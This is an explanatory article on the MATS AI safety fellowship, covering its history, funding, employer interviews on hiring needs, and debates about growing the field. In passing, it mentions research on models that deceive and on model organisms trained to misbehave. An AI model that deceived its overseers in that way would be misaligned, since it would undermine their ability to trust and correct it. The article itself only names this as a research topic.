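# What MATS's leaders have published on AI safety hiring needs and how to train researchers

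## What MATS is and why it set out to enlarge the field

MATS is a fellowship that places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Fellows work mostly in Berkeley or London, and many of their mentors work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Nearly every figure about the programme comes from MATS or its staff.

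Stanford students started MATS in late 2021. SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, ran a six-week trial with Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. He taught the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Participants were paid for ten hours a week to rewrite and extend an existing piece of theory, and Hubinger used the results to choose who would go on to two months of research. Ryan Kidd, who took part while finishing a physics PhD in Australia, remembers five people in the first round. He sent an organiser a document on how he would improve the programme, and the organisers took him on. According to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Kidd and Christian Smith have led MATS since late 2022. Kidd was co-executive director until 2026 and is now chief executive, and Smith is chief operating officer. MATS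 first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars (ML is machine learning), then ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and now Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. Older documents call the fellows "scholars".

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $195,000 for the pilot. In 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave about $15.5 million, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, which also lists $4.6 million from the Good Ventures Foundation. MATS estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800. The 2022–23 cohort had 58 fellows, according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page, and the largest cohort so far had 120, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The latest cohort ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026. MATS offered its fellows $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel.

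### From application to extension

Applicants choose one or more of seven tracks, which range from empirical research to policy and biosecurity. They answer written questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test, and MATS then screens them centrally. In the winter 2027 round, candidates on the empirical track took standard tests of coding and research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants who pass the screening apply to streams, each of which is a research agenda with one or more mentors. Mentors can interview applicants or set work tests, and they rank the people they want. A matching procedure then combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

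After joining, a fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually meets a research manager from MATS's staff as well. Some mentors assign a project, and others let fellows choose from several. In Anthropic's stream, fellows get about a week to try out projects pitched by researchers before stating a preference. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page also lists a written research plan, due midway, and a closing symposium.

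Fellows can then receive an extension, which is a further 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentoring. MATS told applicants in 2026 that over 80% of fellows receive one, but its programme page gives the figure as roughly 80% of fellows who apply. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all fellows apply.

MATS's staff write for funders, would-be fellows and people who run similar programmes. Their retrospectives on single cohorts explain what the programme did, estimate its effects and list what to change. The staff have also interviewed employers about hiring, surveyed alumni, and defended their strategy on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where much of the field argues in public. Kidd told a Japanese audience in 2024 that MATS has a policy of publishing its methods because field-building organisations (those that work to enlarge or strengthen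 a research field) do not compete over them.

### Why grow at all

When SERI advertised the second round in spring 2022, its organisers argued that nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work. They wanted to back many approaches at once, so that they would not all fail for the same reason. They also believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk.

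In his 2024 talk, Kidd estimated the shortage using a borrowed model, which assumes that a problem as hard as the Apollo programme takes about 90,000 scientists and engineers. He did not fully agree with the model. He relied on a forecast that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would arrive in 2031. The safety field was growing by 28% a year, which would multiply its size by about 5.6 in seven years, so it would have needed some 16,000 people in 2024 to reach 90,000 in time. Kidd has elsewhere put its size at 2,000 to 4,000. The Apollo figure is a guess, but even if the problem took only a third as many people, a field that started with 4,000 would still be too small in 2031.

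The comparison leaves open whether adding more researchers would help solve alignment. MATS's staff had already touched on this in 2023, when they said they aimed to "parallelize" the field as much as was prudent given the supply of mentors and talent. They added that if powerful AI were further off, more careful serial research would look wiser, because rapid growth carries risks.

Kidd discussed those risks in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, published on 4 May 2023. Critics had accused AI safety programmes of growing the field too fast. Kidd accepted that the concerns were real and explained what MATS was doing about them.

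### Too few jobs

Critics feared that such programmes would train more researchers than anyone could employ. Kidd's main reply was that some fellows create jobs. Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that took on other researchers: a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Leap Labs, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He expected more funders and employers to arrive as interest in AI rose, and he wanted competent safety researchers inside the new organisations early. MATS offered an extension, then four months long, because two months were sometimes too short to tell who was promising. Kidd also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or picked up skills for a later move.

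That last allowance makes the claim hard to fail. The founders are better evidence, though three young organisations could hardly absorb cohorts of 58.

In later comments, Kidd conceded a good deal to the critics. He wrote that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go somewhere comparable, but doubted that this was true in AI safety. MATS hires about 2% of applicants for its operations jobs. Kidd blames the lack of jobs on a shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers, a theme of his 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*. If he is right, the critics were correct that people struggle to find jobs in the field, and the solution is to start more organisations.

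### Trainees who end up in capabilities work

The fear was that MATS would draw people into machine learning who would then work on capabilities, making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. MATS answered that it had turned few careers in this direction, because most fellows would have ended up in AI anyway. The median fellow was already a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates.

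MATS also recruited mainly through AI safety channels and deliberately made itself less attractive than industry. It paid much less than the median fellow could earn as an industry intern, and it expected applicants to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. This requirement looks looser now, since MATS told applicants in 2026 that they needed no prior experience in AI safety.

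Kidd estimated that one additional median fellow working on safety has as much impact as five to ten additional median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety has more easy problems left. He argued that even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, the other fellows would far outweigh them.

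If the estimate is right, five people lost to capabilities from a cohort of 58 would cancel the good done by at most one of the remaining 53. MATS would then do net harm only if more than five in six of its fellows went into capabilities, or more than ten in eleven at the estimate's higher rate. The estimate's weakness is that it assumes a median capabilities researcher. MATS is highly selective and many of its mentors work at frontier labs, so a fellow who moves into capabilities is unlikely to be a median researcher there and may well work on the most powerful models.

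One reader thought the worry was out of date, since anyone seeking money or status already knew to go into AI. MATS's staff agreed that they added little to the hype, and they had begun to advertise more widely. But they still selected for motivation, because easy access to scientists at frontier labs could attract people with no interest in reducing the risk.

In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* made the argument again, using invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio would be 10:1. If MATS then added 500 people to each group, there would be 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would fall to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic, so the actual ratio should fall further.

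The ratio improves because the safety field is small. Adding 500 people enlarges it by 50%, while adding the same number to capabilities enlarges that field by 5%. More generally, the ratio improves whenever a programme sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. This test is very lenient, since a programme that lost 900 of its 1,000 trainees to capabilities would still pass, with a ratio of 9.9:1.

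Whether the ratio is the right measure depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and the speed of progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. The extra 500 capabilities researchers bring the date forward to about nine and a half years. By then, 1,500 safety researchers will have done about 14,300 years of work, compared with 10,000 without the programme. If safety depends on the total work done, the programme helps, and the ratio measures the gain exactly.

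But almost six months have been lost. Legislation, treaties and research that must be done in sequence need calendar time, which extra safety researchers cannot replace. Anyone who thinks safety depends mostly on these will count each added capabilities researcher as a loss, whatever happens to the ratio. Six months is probably an overestimate, since progress also depends on computing power, and 500 is nearly as many people as MATS had trained in total by mid-2026. But the objection would still apply to a smaller loss, because it concerns the direction of the effect.

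In a reply in the same thread, MATS gave a higher break-even point of about 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though it said ten "isn't crazy". It also said that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in capabilities. Estimates of the break-even point range from five to 100 and are rough judgements, so relying on any one of them would be a mistake.

Other commenters doubted that the two columns were the right ones. One suggested that much safety research makes today's models dependable without helping to control systems far more capable than people. Such work might mostly speed up AI, in which case the people doing it would belong in the other column. Another argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of earlier field-building, and that field-building has therefore probably done net harm so far. Someone replied that anyone who blames field-building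 for the labs must also credit it with the public movement that worries about the danger. That is fair, but it doesn't show how large either effect is.

### Newcomers and the quality of thinking

The critics also feared that an influx of newcomers who were naive or too ready to defer to their seniors would lower the standard of reasoning in the field. MATS replied that fellows own their projects, spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, and can change mentors, as several had. One month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan that named the danger the project addressed and explained how the research would reduce it. Seminars presented opposing views, and MATS mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. The staff's slogan was "download but don't defer", meaning that fellows should learn how their mentor sees the problem and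 then question it. MATS's reply describes how it tries to produce good judgement but includes no measure of whether fellows reason better at the end.

A reader argued that a programme that discourages deference may make naivety worse, because newcomers are often naive from learning from other newcomers instead of from experienced people. He agreed with the researcher Richard Ngo that the field lacked mentorship, and he wanted more mentors who were willing to teach. MATS replied that it guards against both problems. It seldom takes a fellow without a mentor, because mentors' accumulated knowledge is what gets a new researcher started, and it uses peers and debate to keep the mentors' views from becoming doctrine.

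No one disputed that mentors were scarce. In 2022 the organisers had named mentor time as their limiting constraint, and they preferred rejecting a strong applicant to burdening a mentor with a weak one. Kidd has since given the same reason for concentrating on people already close to the field: new researchers take a long time to train, many drop out, and they can learn much of what they need only through apprenticeship to a small group. To make mentors' time go further, MATS hired staff in the winter of 2022–23 to coach fellows on research strategy. It kept the coaching separate from evaluation so that fellows could raise problems they would hide from a mentor.

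MATS has also found many more mentors. That winter, 58 fellows shared 17 mentors, or 3.4 fellows per mentor. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and by summer 2026 there were 120 fellows and 100 mentors. These counts reveal little about how many hours mentors spend with fellows, and the load is uneven. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, has worked with about 60 fellows on his own. Some of the new mentors are former fellows, such as Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, who was a fellow in the winter of 2022–23.

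## The 2024 report on what technical safety teams wanted to hire

Mentors' time is scarce, so MATS has to choose which kinds of researcher to spend it on. By 2024 its staff thought the field had grown too large for a few people to judge its needs by intuition, so they asked employers. MATS held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of that year, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours. On 24 May 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues posted the results on LessWrong as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*.

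The anonymous interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. MATS published what it called a distilled consensus and attributed no view to any person or organisation. It did not say how many people held each view or worked for each kind of employer, so a reader can't tell whether a finding comes from two interviews or ten.

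The report covers technical work only. MATS left out governance organisations because it doubted it had enough data on them. It also had little to offer pure theorists, since it believed there were few jobs or grants for theory without a strong basis in experiment.

The staff set out to check a common claim that the field's main shortage was of people to lead research, and found it partly true. Medium-sized organisations wanted more leadership, but even there the ability to work with people often mattered more than ideas. Most small organisations already had plenty of ideas from their founders and advisers.

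### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong at running experiments quickly and using each result to choose the next experiment. The main example is Ethan Perez, and the others are Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks. A new iterator may take up a problem simply because other people call it useful. An experienced one predicts how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run as soon as computing power becomes free. Iterators can develop research taste along the way.

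Connectors link theory and experiment and start new lines of research. The examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Alex Turner and Evan Hubinger, who was MATS's first mentor. Most connectors can design and run experiments, but they choose them based on their own theory of the problem. They usually take a long time to produce anything useful, because they first have to absorb many ways of thinking about AI.

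Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is managing, coordinating or communicating. MATS put its own staff and those of most field-building organisations in this group, but named no individual amplifiers. It meant the types loosely. Few people fit only one, and the differences shrink with experience.

### What each employer wanted

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
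|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The frontier labs wanted experienced iterators to work through long lists of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every role also required excellent software skills, because a weaker programmer could get lost in a large company's code.

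Most small organisations existed to pursue one connector's idea, so they wanted people to test that idea and had very little use for another connector. They were also short of money, and their founders could usually manage a handful of people themselves. At around 20 staff, organisations began to need amplifiers to run projects and look after people.

The last row of the table is based on less direct evidence. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few established directions. yams and colleagues inferred from this that funders would prefer independent researchers to work like iterators. Universities also wanted iterators most, but they valued connectors more than the labs or small organisations did. They particularly wanted research that linked today's language models to older ideas about AI.

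A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, disputed the report's row for frontier labs. The team had recently named managers as its most important hire. The commenter also thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's main papers would have been impossible without them. MATS replied that research engineers are largely a kind of iterator. It agreed that managers were valuable, and estimated that each one allows a team to add five to ten more iterators. On that view, a manager accounts for about half the team's output, equivalent to that of 2.5 to 5 employees.

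This reply suggests that the ranking mostly reflects how many people employers wanted rather than how much each hire was worth. According to MATS, a typical request was for about 50 iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors. That is five iterators for each amplifier, so by MATS's rule each amplifier is worth about 2.5 iterators. A programme with one free place would then do better to train an amplifier, at least until the employer had its ten. MATS said the rule holds only if the employer could not have hired the iterators without the manager. It also noted that many organisations promote managers from within, which reduces the number anyone needs to train.

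Another commenter thought that demand was a poor guide to impact, because if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably made the easy discoveries and the next iterator will add less. MATS answered that it would raise the figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude, because each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators with enough managers and money. But even two orders of magnitude would mean 10,000 people, 2.5 times Kidd's highest estimate of the size of the whole field. There may well be enough experiments for that many people, but nobody could have employed them.

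In the same reply, MATS thought that five iterators, one amplifier and one connector would achieve more together than 30 iterators. This is a better argument for variety than any the reply gives for ranking the types.

### From demand to training

MATS can't decide whom to train only by what employers want, since employers may be able to find some of those people elsewhere. So yams and colleagues asked how hard each type is to find outside the field, to recognise and to develop.

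Amplifiers are common outside the field. Ordinary jobs and business courses teach most of what they need, and safety organisations often hire people who know little about AI safety. Even so, too few were entering the field, and too few researchers were moving into management. MATS's explanation was that an amplifier also has to know how the field works, and that people who know this well may tend to be weaker managers. Growing organisations said they would have liked amplifiers with a strong research vision, but that people with such a vision seemed worse at compromise. They chose people who could compromise, because their existing leaders could supply the vision.

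Iterators are harder to find outside the field, because they need deep technical skills and may take six months or more to retrain. But they are easy to recognise. If two researchers have spent the same time in academia and one has written many more papers of equal quality, MATS considers that one the better iterator. Similarly, if two applicants get the same score on a programming test, MATS considers the faster one the better iterator. Iterators are also fairly simple to train, because a technically able person with a problem to solve and a supportive community can produce useful research quite soon.

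Connectors are the hardest to hire, train and identify. According to yams and colleagues, hiring them from outside is nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it, in long conversations with experts who have little time. A few interviewees believed that intelligence tests or programming tests could identify a promising connector, but most thought this required several experts, usually talking with the person over weeks. One suggested that MATS interview every applicant who passed an initial screening, and some mentors were already interviewing more than 10% of their applicants.

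It is also hard to tell whether a connector is right. Many of them have theories about AI systems far more capable than any that existed in 2024, so experiments could not yet correct those theories. When MATS asked one interviewee whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said "the ideas would have to be really good". Many aspiring connectors applied to MATS, but few employers wanted one without a strong record.

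MATS decided to favour iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place, and who can often fill a connector's role once they have enough experience. It also decided not to select strongly against amplifiers, because they help organisations grow and so create jobs for everyone else. For connectors, it would treat its programme more as a residency than a bootcamp, giving them regular contact with good researchers and putting little weight on their short-term output.

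The plan for connectors is hard to carry out in ten weeks. Even with the longest extension now offered, a fellow gets little more than a year in total, and mentors have to decide early who deserves an extension. When they decide, they may find it hard to tell a connector who hasn't produced anything yet from someone who never will.

yams and colleagues warned that their ranking held only for that moment, since interviewees disagreed about future needs. MATS held another 23 interviews at the end of 2025.

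### Selection and seminars

MATS admitted that its results depended largely on whom it selected. People usually need years to learn to contribute to the field, so yams and colleagues thought it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from nothing. This again favours iterators, because papers, code and timed tests show how far they have come, while nothing so simple exists for connectors. Selection also makes the later success of fellows weak evidence for the training, because many of them might have succeeded anyway.

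MATS required its third cohort to attend seminars but made them optional for the fourth and fifth. Fellows in the third cohort rated the seminars lower. Fellows also valued introductory readings on AI safety more when they were optional. MATS concluded that compulsory sessions take time from research and that fellows know best what they need.

The ratings probably exaggerate the difference, because when attendance is optional, people who expect to dislike a seminar stay away and don't rate it. Suppose four of ten fellows would give a seminar eight points and the other six would give it four. If all ten attend, the average is 5.6. If only the first four attend, the same seminar averages 8. MATS's decision still makes sense in this example, because the other six save time. But the higher rating doesn't show that anyone learned more, and a fellow can easily misjudge an unfamiliar subject.

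Attendance at optional seminars fell as fellows became absorbed in their projects, and MATS suspected that some had come mainly to make friends. The fourth cohort had far more seminars than the fifth, sometimes eight a week, but its ratings and attendance were lower. MATS thought this was partly because it had kept its best speakers for the fifth cohort, and partly because seminars seemed more special when there were fewer of them. It decided to offer less and put more effort into collecting resources for the particular situations fellows face.

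### Founders and the limits of asking employers

The interviews don't capture the need for people who would start something new. A reader whom MATS addressed as Jamie said that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

Suppose ten small organisations each grew out of a connector's idea, and each now wants to hire three iterators. Interviewers would find demand for 30 iterators and no connectors. If another connector founded a similar organisation, it would create three more jobs for iterators, but interviewers would still find no demand for connectors.

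MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about who was needed to found organisations, because the answer depended on a larger, complicated question about the field's strategy. That is a fair limit on the report's findings, but the decision to favour iterators applies to every place in a cohort, including places that might have gone to founders. Kidd later argued that the field undervalues founders, which makes the omission look more serious.

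The funders' answers are some evidence that the low demand for connectors doesn't come only from asking small organisations that already have one. Funders would have to pay for new organisations, and those MATS interviewed did not want many speculative new agendas. A few good founders could still be very valuable, but most aspiring connectors will not become good founders, and yams and colleagues had no reliable way to tell which ones would.

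### Whether to follow demand at all

The strongest disagreement in the LessWrong comments was about whether the field's preferences were worth following. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen took "talent needs" to mean the skills the world needs. MATS's staff explained that they meant existing jobs and grants that could use talented people, and were not saying which jobs ought to exist. Benson-Tilsen accepted this but still thought newcomers would get the wrong message. In Benson-Tilsen's view, the best direct help for alignment would come from new ideas outside the current approaches, and the most able newcomers should try to find them. Benson-Tilsen thought the field's money, attention and opportunities to collaborate were pushing those newcomers elsewhere.

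Benson-Tilsen called this the streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Researchers study today's language models because they can run quick experiments on them, and leave harder questions for later. One of the hardest is how to understand a mind that invents ways of thinking new to humanity. One commenter replied that interpretability was heading towards such questions. Another argued that researchers can make more questions tractable, and that useful research often begins when a very simple experiment gives a surprising result. Benson-Tilsen saw few signs that researchers were moving to the harder questions quickly enough. Training iterators is a sensible way to reach the hard problems if tractable work leads to them, but otherwise it will mostly produce more of the same research, however many employers want iterators.

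Benson-Tilsen also described how the pattern could sustain itself. Funders depend on people they trust, and their sense of what is important builds up over thousands of small conversations. If those conversations are all about established approaches, a young person who wants three years to think about alignment from scratch will seem like a poor investment. Few people then try, so hardly anyone ends up waiting for such funding.

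MATS's staff replied that misleading newcomers about the job market would help no one. They said they wanted to support novel ideas too, but that people pursuing them would find few mentors, jobs or grants. They were not sure it would be right, even with much more money, to give unconditional stipends to people who had no mentors and no way to learn whether they were making progress. They suggested PhDs, which can provide three to five years of funding and a lot of freedom. Benson-Tilsen thought supervisors and the pressure to publish would discourage the most exploratory work, and guessed that only one or two of about a dozen professors on one list of possible supervisors would gladly support it.

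Another commenter, who was otherwise enthusiastic about MATS, said that meeting the needs of safety teams was "simply the wrong goal" if the field was going in a poor direction. The commenter thought this was likely because the field understood its own problem badly, companies had strong commercial motives, and nobody had a clear measure of progress. Work with quick, visible results would attract money and people whether or not it was the most important.

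The commenter imagined a field with 10,000 people working on interpretability and ten on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Nearly all the jobs, grants and ready-made research questions would be in interpretability, even if agent foundations were the better approach. A programme that allotted places by demand would train 1,000 people in interpretability for each one in agent foundations, and so preserve the imbalance. The example shows that MATS can't judge from demand whether the smaller group deserves more people, and would need its own view of which research is best.

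The commenter accepted that MATS should still largely serve existing employers, and that challenging funders might put its own funding at risk. But MATS had more influence over funders than most, and the commenter wanted it to argue for what it thought most important. The staff member who replied deferred the question of MATS's priorities, which were under review, and invited grant proposals through Manifund, a funding platform.

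Other readers questioned whether safety researchers should fill every vacancy at a frontier lab. One saw about a 40% chance that, four years later, it would seem clearly right for alignment researchers to have stopped working at OpenAI altogether. Another replied that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work there, the stronger the case for any one of them to do so. A third answered that junior staff could change almost nothing from inside and that their presence would help the company look safer than it was. Anyone who accepts this argument should discount some of the labs' demand for iterators when deciding whom to train.

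### What fellows work on in 2026

Fellowship projects are one sign of which side has prevailed. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn, and sorts the projects of MATS and three similar programmes by theme. A project can fall under several themes. For example, SPAR, one of the other programmes, listed 137 projects for spring 2026, and one of them, on finding signs of deception inside models, is labelled alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The labels therefore add up to more than the number of projects, and a popular label may cover quite different kinds of work.

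In summer 2026, many MATS mentors jointly offered a "megastream" of empirical research on language models. Its subjects included AI control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model could do), scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check), model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them), security, and model welfare. Most of this work suits iterators. By one rough estimate, more than 80% of full-time technical safety researchers do empirical work, and so do most teams on fellowships.

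MATS still has places for people with other interests. In the same summer, fellows could join the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded and works mainly on theory. But one visitor to a MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, though the visitor granted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months. The visitor remembered a three-month internship in 2017 that was mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety.

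## Hiring needs in late 2025 and the case for fellowships over degrees

By the end of 2025, many safety teams had nobody to spare for training junior researchers. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year to update MATS's 2024 report. The interviewees included people from frontier labs, think tanks, non-profits, companies and government bodies. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and gave almost no counts. He spoke to fewer people in governance, so his findings about technical work are better supported.

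### Too few supervisors

Talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could absorb them, and Teichman traced this to a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so more money doesn't automatically create more places. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. A bad hire uses up a supervisor's time, so employers want strong evidence before they make an offer. They give more weight to their own experience of working with a candidate, or that of a trusted colleague, than to degrees, interviews or even published papers.

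Kidd described the same problem in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that one person there had 18 direct reports. A team that triples in a year has two newcomers for every existing member. If only a quarter of the existing members can supervise, each supervisor has eight people to train. Employers therefore also ask whether a recruit could soon manage other people.

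Hiring faces obstacles besides supervision. Some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Frontier labs also separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. Engineers doing the second job have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can learn this outside a lab, and the labs mostly give the work to senior engineers who already know their systems, so more supervisors would not open many of these jobs to fellows.

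Meanwhile, many people are trying to enter the field. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that the number of working researchers was growing by 25% a year. In a field of 2,000 to 4,000 people, that implies 500 to 1,000 new places a year, or one for every two to five people finishing a fellowship. The true ratio is probably somewhat better, because people leave jobs and some fellows attend more than one programme. In Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 21.5% of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had attended at least one other.

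### Coding tools and junior jobs

Teichman heard that AI coding tools can make junior engineers more of a burden on the people who have the least time. Some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features without help. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed something badly and tell it what to fix, but juniors often accept the code, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

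The same change could make connectors more valuable. Suppose a connector thinks of one good experiment a week and an iterator takes four weeks to run it. The team needs four iterators to keep up. If AI agents cut the time to one week, the team needs only one iterator, and it can do more useful research only if someone has more good ideas. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work, but at the time they preferred to hire iterators.

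A reader asked whether anyone had checked how well the 2024 report had held up, and worried that the jobs for connectors and amplifiers might never appear. Teichman replied that MATS hadn't formally assessed this. His impression was that the three types were still useful, but that labs now wanted something closer to a mix of connector and iterator, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste". He thought the predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change", and suggested looking again in two years. But the 2024 report mostly described demand at the time and made few predictions that could fail, so its record is weak evidence of how far to trust employers' forecasts.

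In January 2026, Kidd instead expected amplifiers to be the type most in demand within a year or two, because AI tools were reducing the technical skill a researcher needs and would leave management as the bottleneck. The tools may well make writing code easier and judging it more important. Kidd agreed with Teichman's interviewees that skill at running experiments would count for less, but disagreed with them about what would replace it.

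### Longer tests and shorter trials

Employers wanted different things from training programmes. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would produce little research but let them screen four to five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into a twelve-week fellowship, so screening that many would also require more people in each trial.

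In twelve weeks, a programme that can supervise 40 people at once could watch 40 people for the whole period or 120 people for four weeks each. If one candidate in ten can work independently, the first group would include about four such people and the second about twelve. With short trials, the programme would meet more good researchers but find them harder to recognise. A month may be enough to learn whether someone can work with a particular team. Independence takes longer to judge, since a project usually has to run into trouble before anyone can see how the researcher copes alone. The programme could use short trials to choose people for long placements, but both stages would need supervisors.

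Another proposal would take much less of their time. Each fellow would leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Academic references are of little use to employers because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers can learn more from an established safety researcher whose standards they know. But mentors also want their fellows to find jobs, and a strict mentor would hurt their fellows' chances, so the evaluations could become inflated and less useful if they become routine. Asking mentors to rank fellows against one another would reduce this inflation.

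Technical employers also wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases. For governance, the recommendation was to place fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Many technically strong applicants for governance jobs didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and people learn much of this only on the job.

### Founders as a way to create jobs

In November 2025, Kidd had proposed another way for the field to absorb more people. He argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that it gives too much status to researchers and writers, and too little to people who start organisations. He wanted podcasts and careers advisers to promote founding, funders to invite applications for new organisations, and shared offices to hold events for aspiring founders. He declared a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and field-builder himself. He described the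 post as "a lot of hot takes" with less support than he would have liked, and credited ChatGPT as co-author.

Kidd had in mind a field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At the current growth rate of 25% a year, it would be about six times larger by then. Growing tenfold would require 33% a year, a moderate acceleration, but growing a hundredfold would require 78%, more than three times the current rate.

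New organisations create jobs, but they also need supervisors. If a senior researcher leaves a lab to start one, the people they managed need a new supervisor, and the field has no more supervisors than before. Founding helps most when it brings in experienced managers from outside the field, or gives responsibility to people who were ready to supervise but weren't doing so. One commenter recommended founding only after some experience in the field, and struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Someone asked in reply whether Apollo Research had started with one.

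A critic with long experience of judging grant applications agreed that more people should start organisations, but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The critic said that if the aim were just to employ more people, large organisations such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could already take them. Kidd answered that a great founder would do more for the field by starting something new. The critic also feared that young founders would end up selling training environments for AI models to the big labs, and guessed that this would make things worse. Kidd knew of only two such companies, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

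They disagreed most about quality. Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the fear of diluting the field, because grantmakers and later-stage programmes could keep their standards high. The critic thought rejected candidates would turn against the people judging them and try to distort their judgement. This would make good candidates harder to identify, which would be particularly damaging in a field that hires on trust.

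Kidd said that MATS had raised its admission standards with every programme. It had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings and fellows' coding test scores had risen. The critic was astonished, and thought that the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts and that half of fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd said this was wrong in his experience. He agreed that fellows spent more time on experiments and less on strategy than three years earlier, but thought this was good.

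The acceptance rate is inconclusive, as Kidd agreed, because many weak or insincere applicants would also lower it. The ratings are better evidence, but they could have risen because newer mentors care mainly about machine learning skill. The critic asked whether MATS had each mentor's ratings over time, which would help test this. Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. They said the eighth had fewer people who stood out, but also fewer very weak ones, and that most were very concerned about the risk. MATS has probably become better at choosing strong experimenters, but none of its measures shows whether fellows understand the wider problem.

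In 2023, Kidd was more patient with warnings about growth, calling them "real and important" in his post for MATS. By 2025, he was complaining that training programmes and incubators had arrived late, and that frontier AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year without worrying about dilution. He still relied on strict selection but now treated slow growth as the greater danger. The comparison with AI companies is weak, because they can hire almost anyone with the right skills, while safety organisations also need people who care about the risk. In autumn 2026, MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders and began running three cohorts a year.

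### Fellowship or PhD

The shortage of supervisors supports arguments for both fellowships and PhDs. A fellowship is a quick way to earn a reference that employers trust. But employers most lack people who can choose a research direction and guide others, and a PhD may be better training for that.

Fellowships are faster than PhDs. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applications for the winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026, and the programme runs from 19 January to 10 April. Even with a 12-month extension, a fellow would finish in spring 2028. Someone who applies for a PhD in December 2026 will usually start in autumn 2027 and then need three to seven years to finish.

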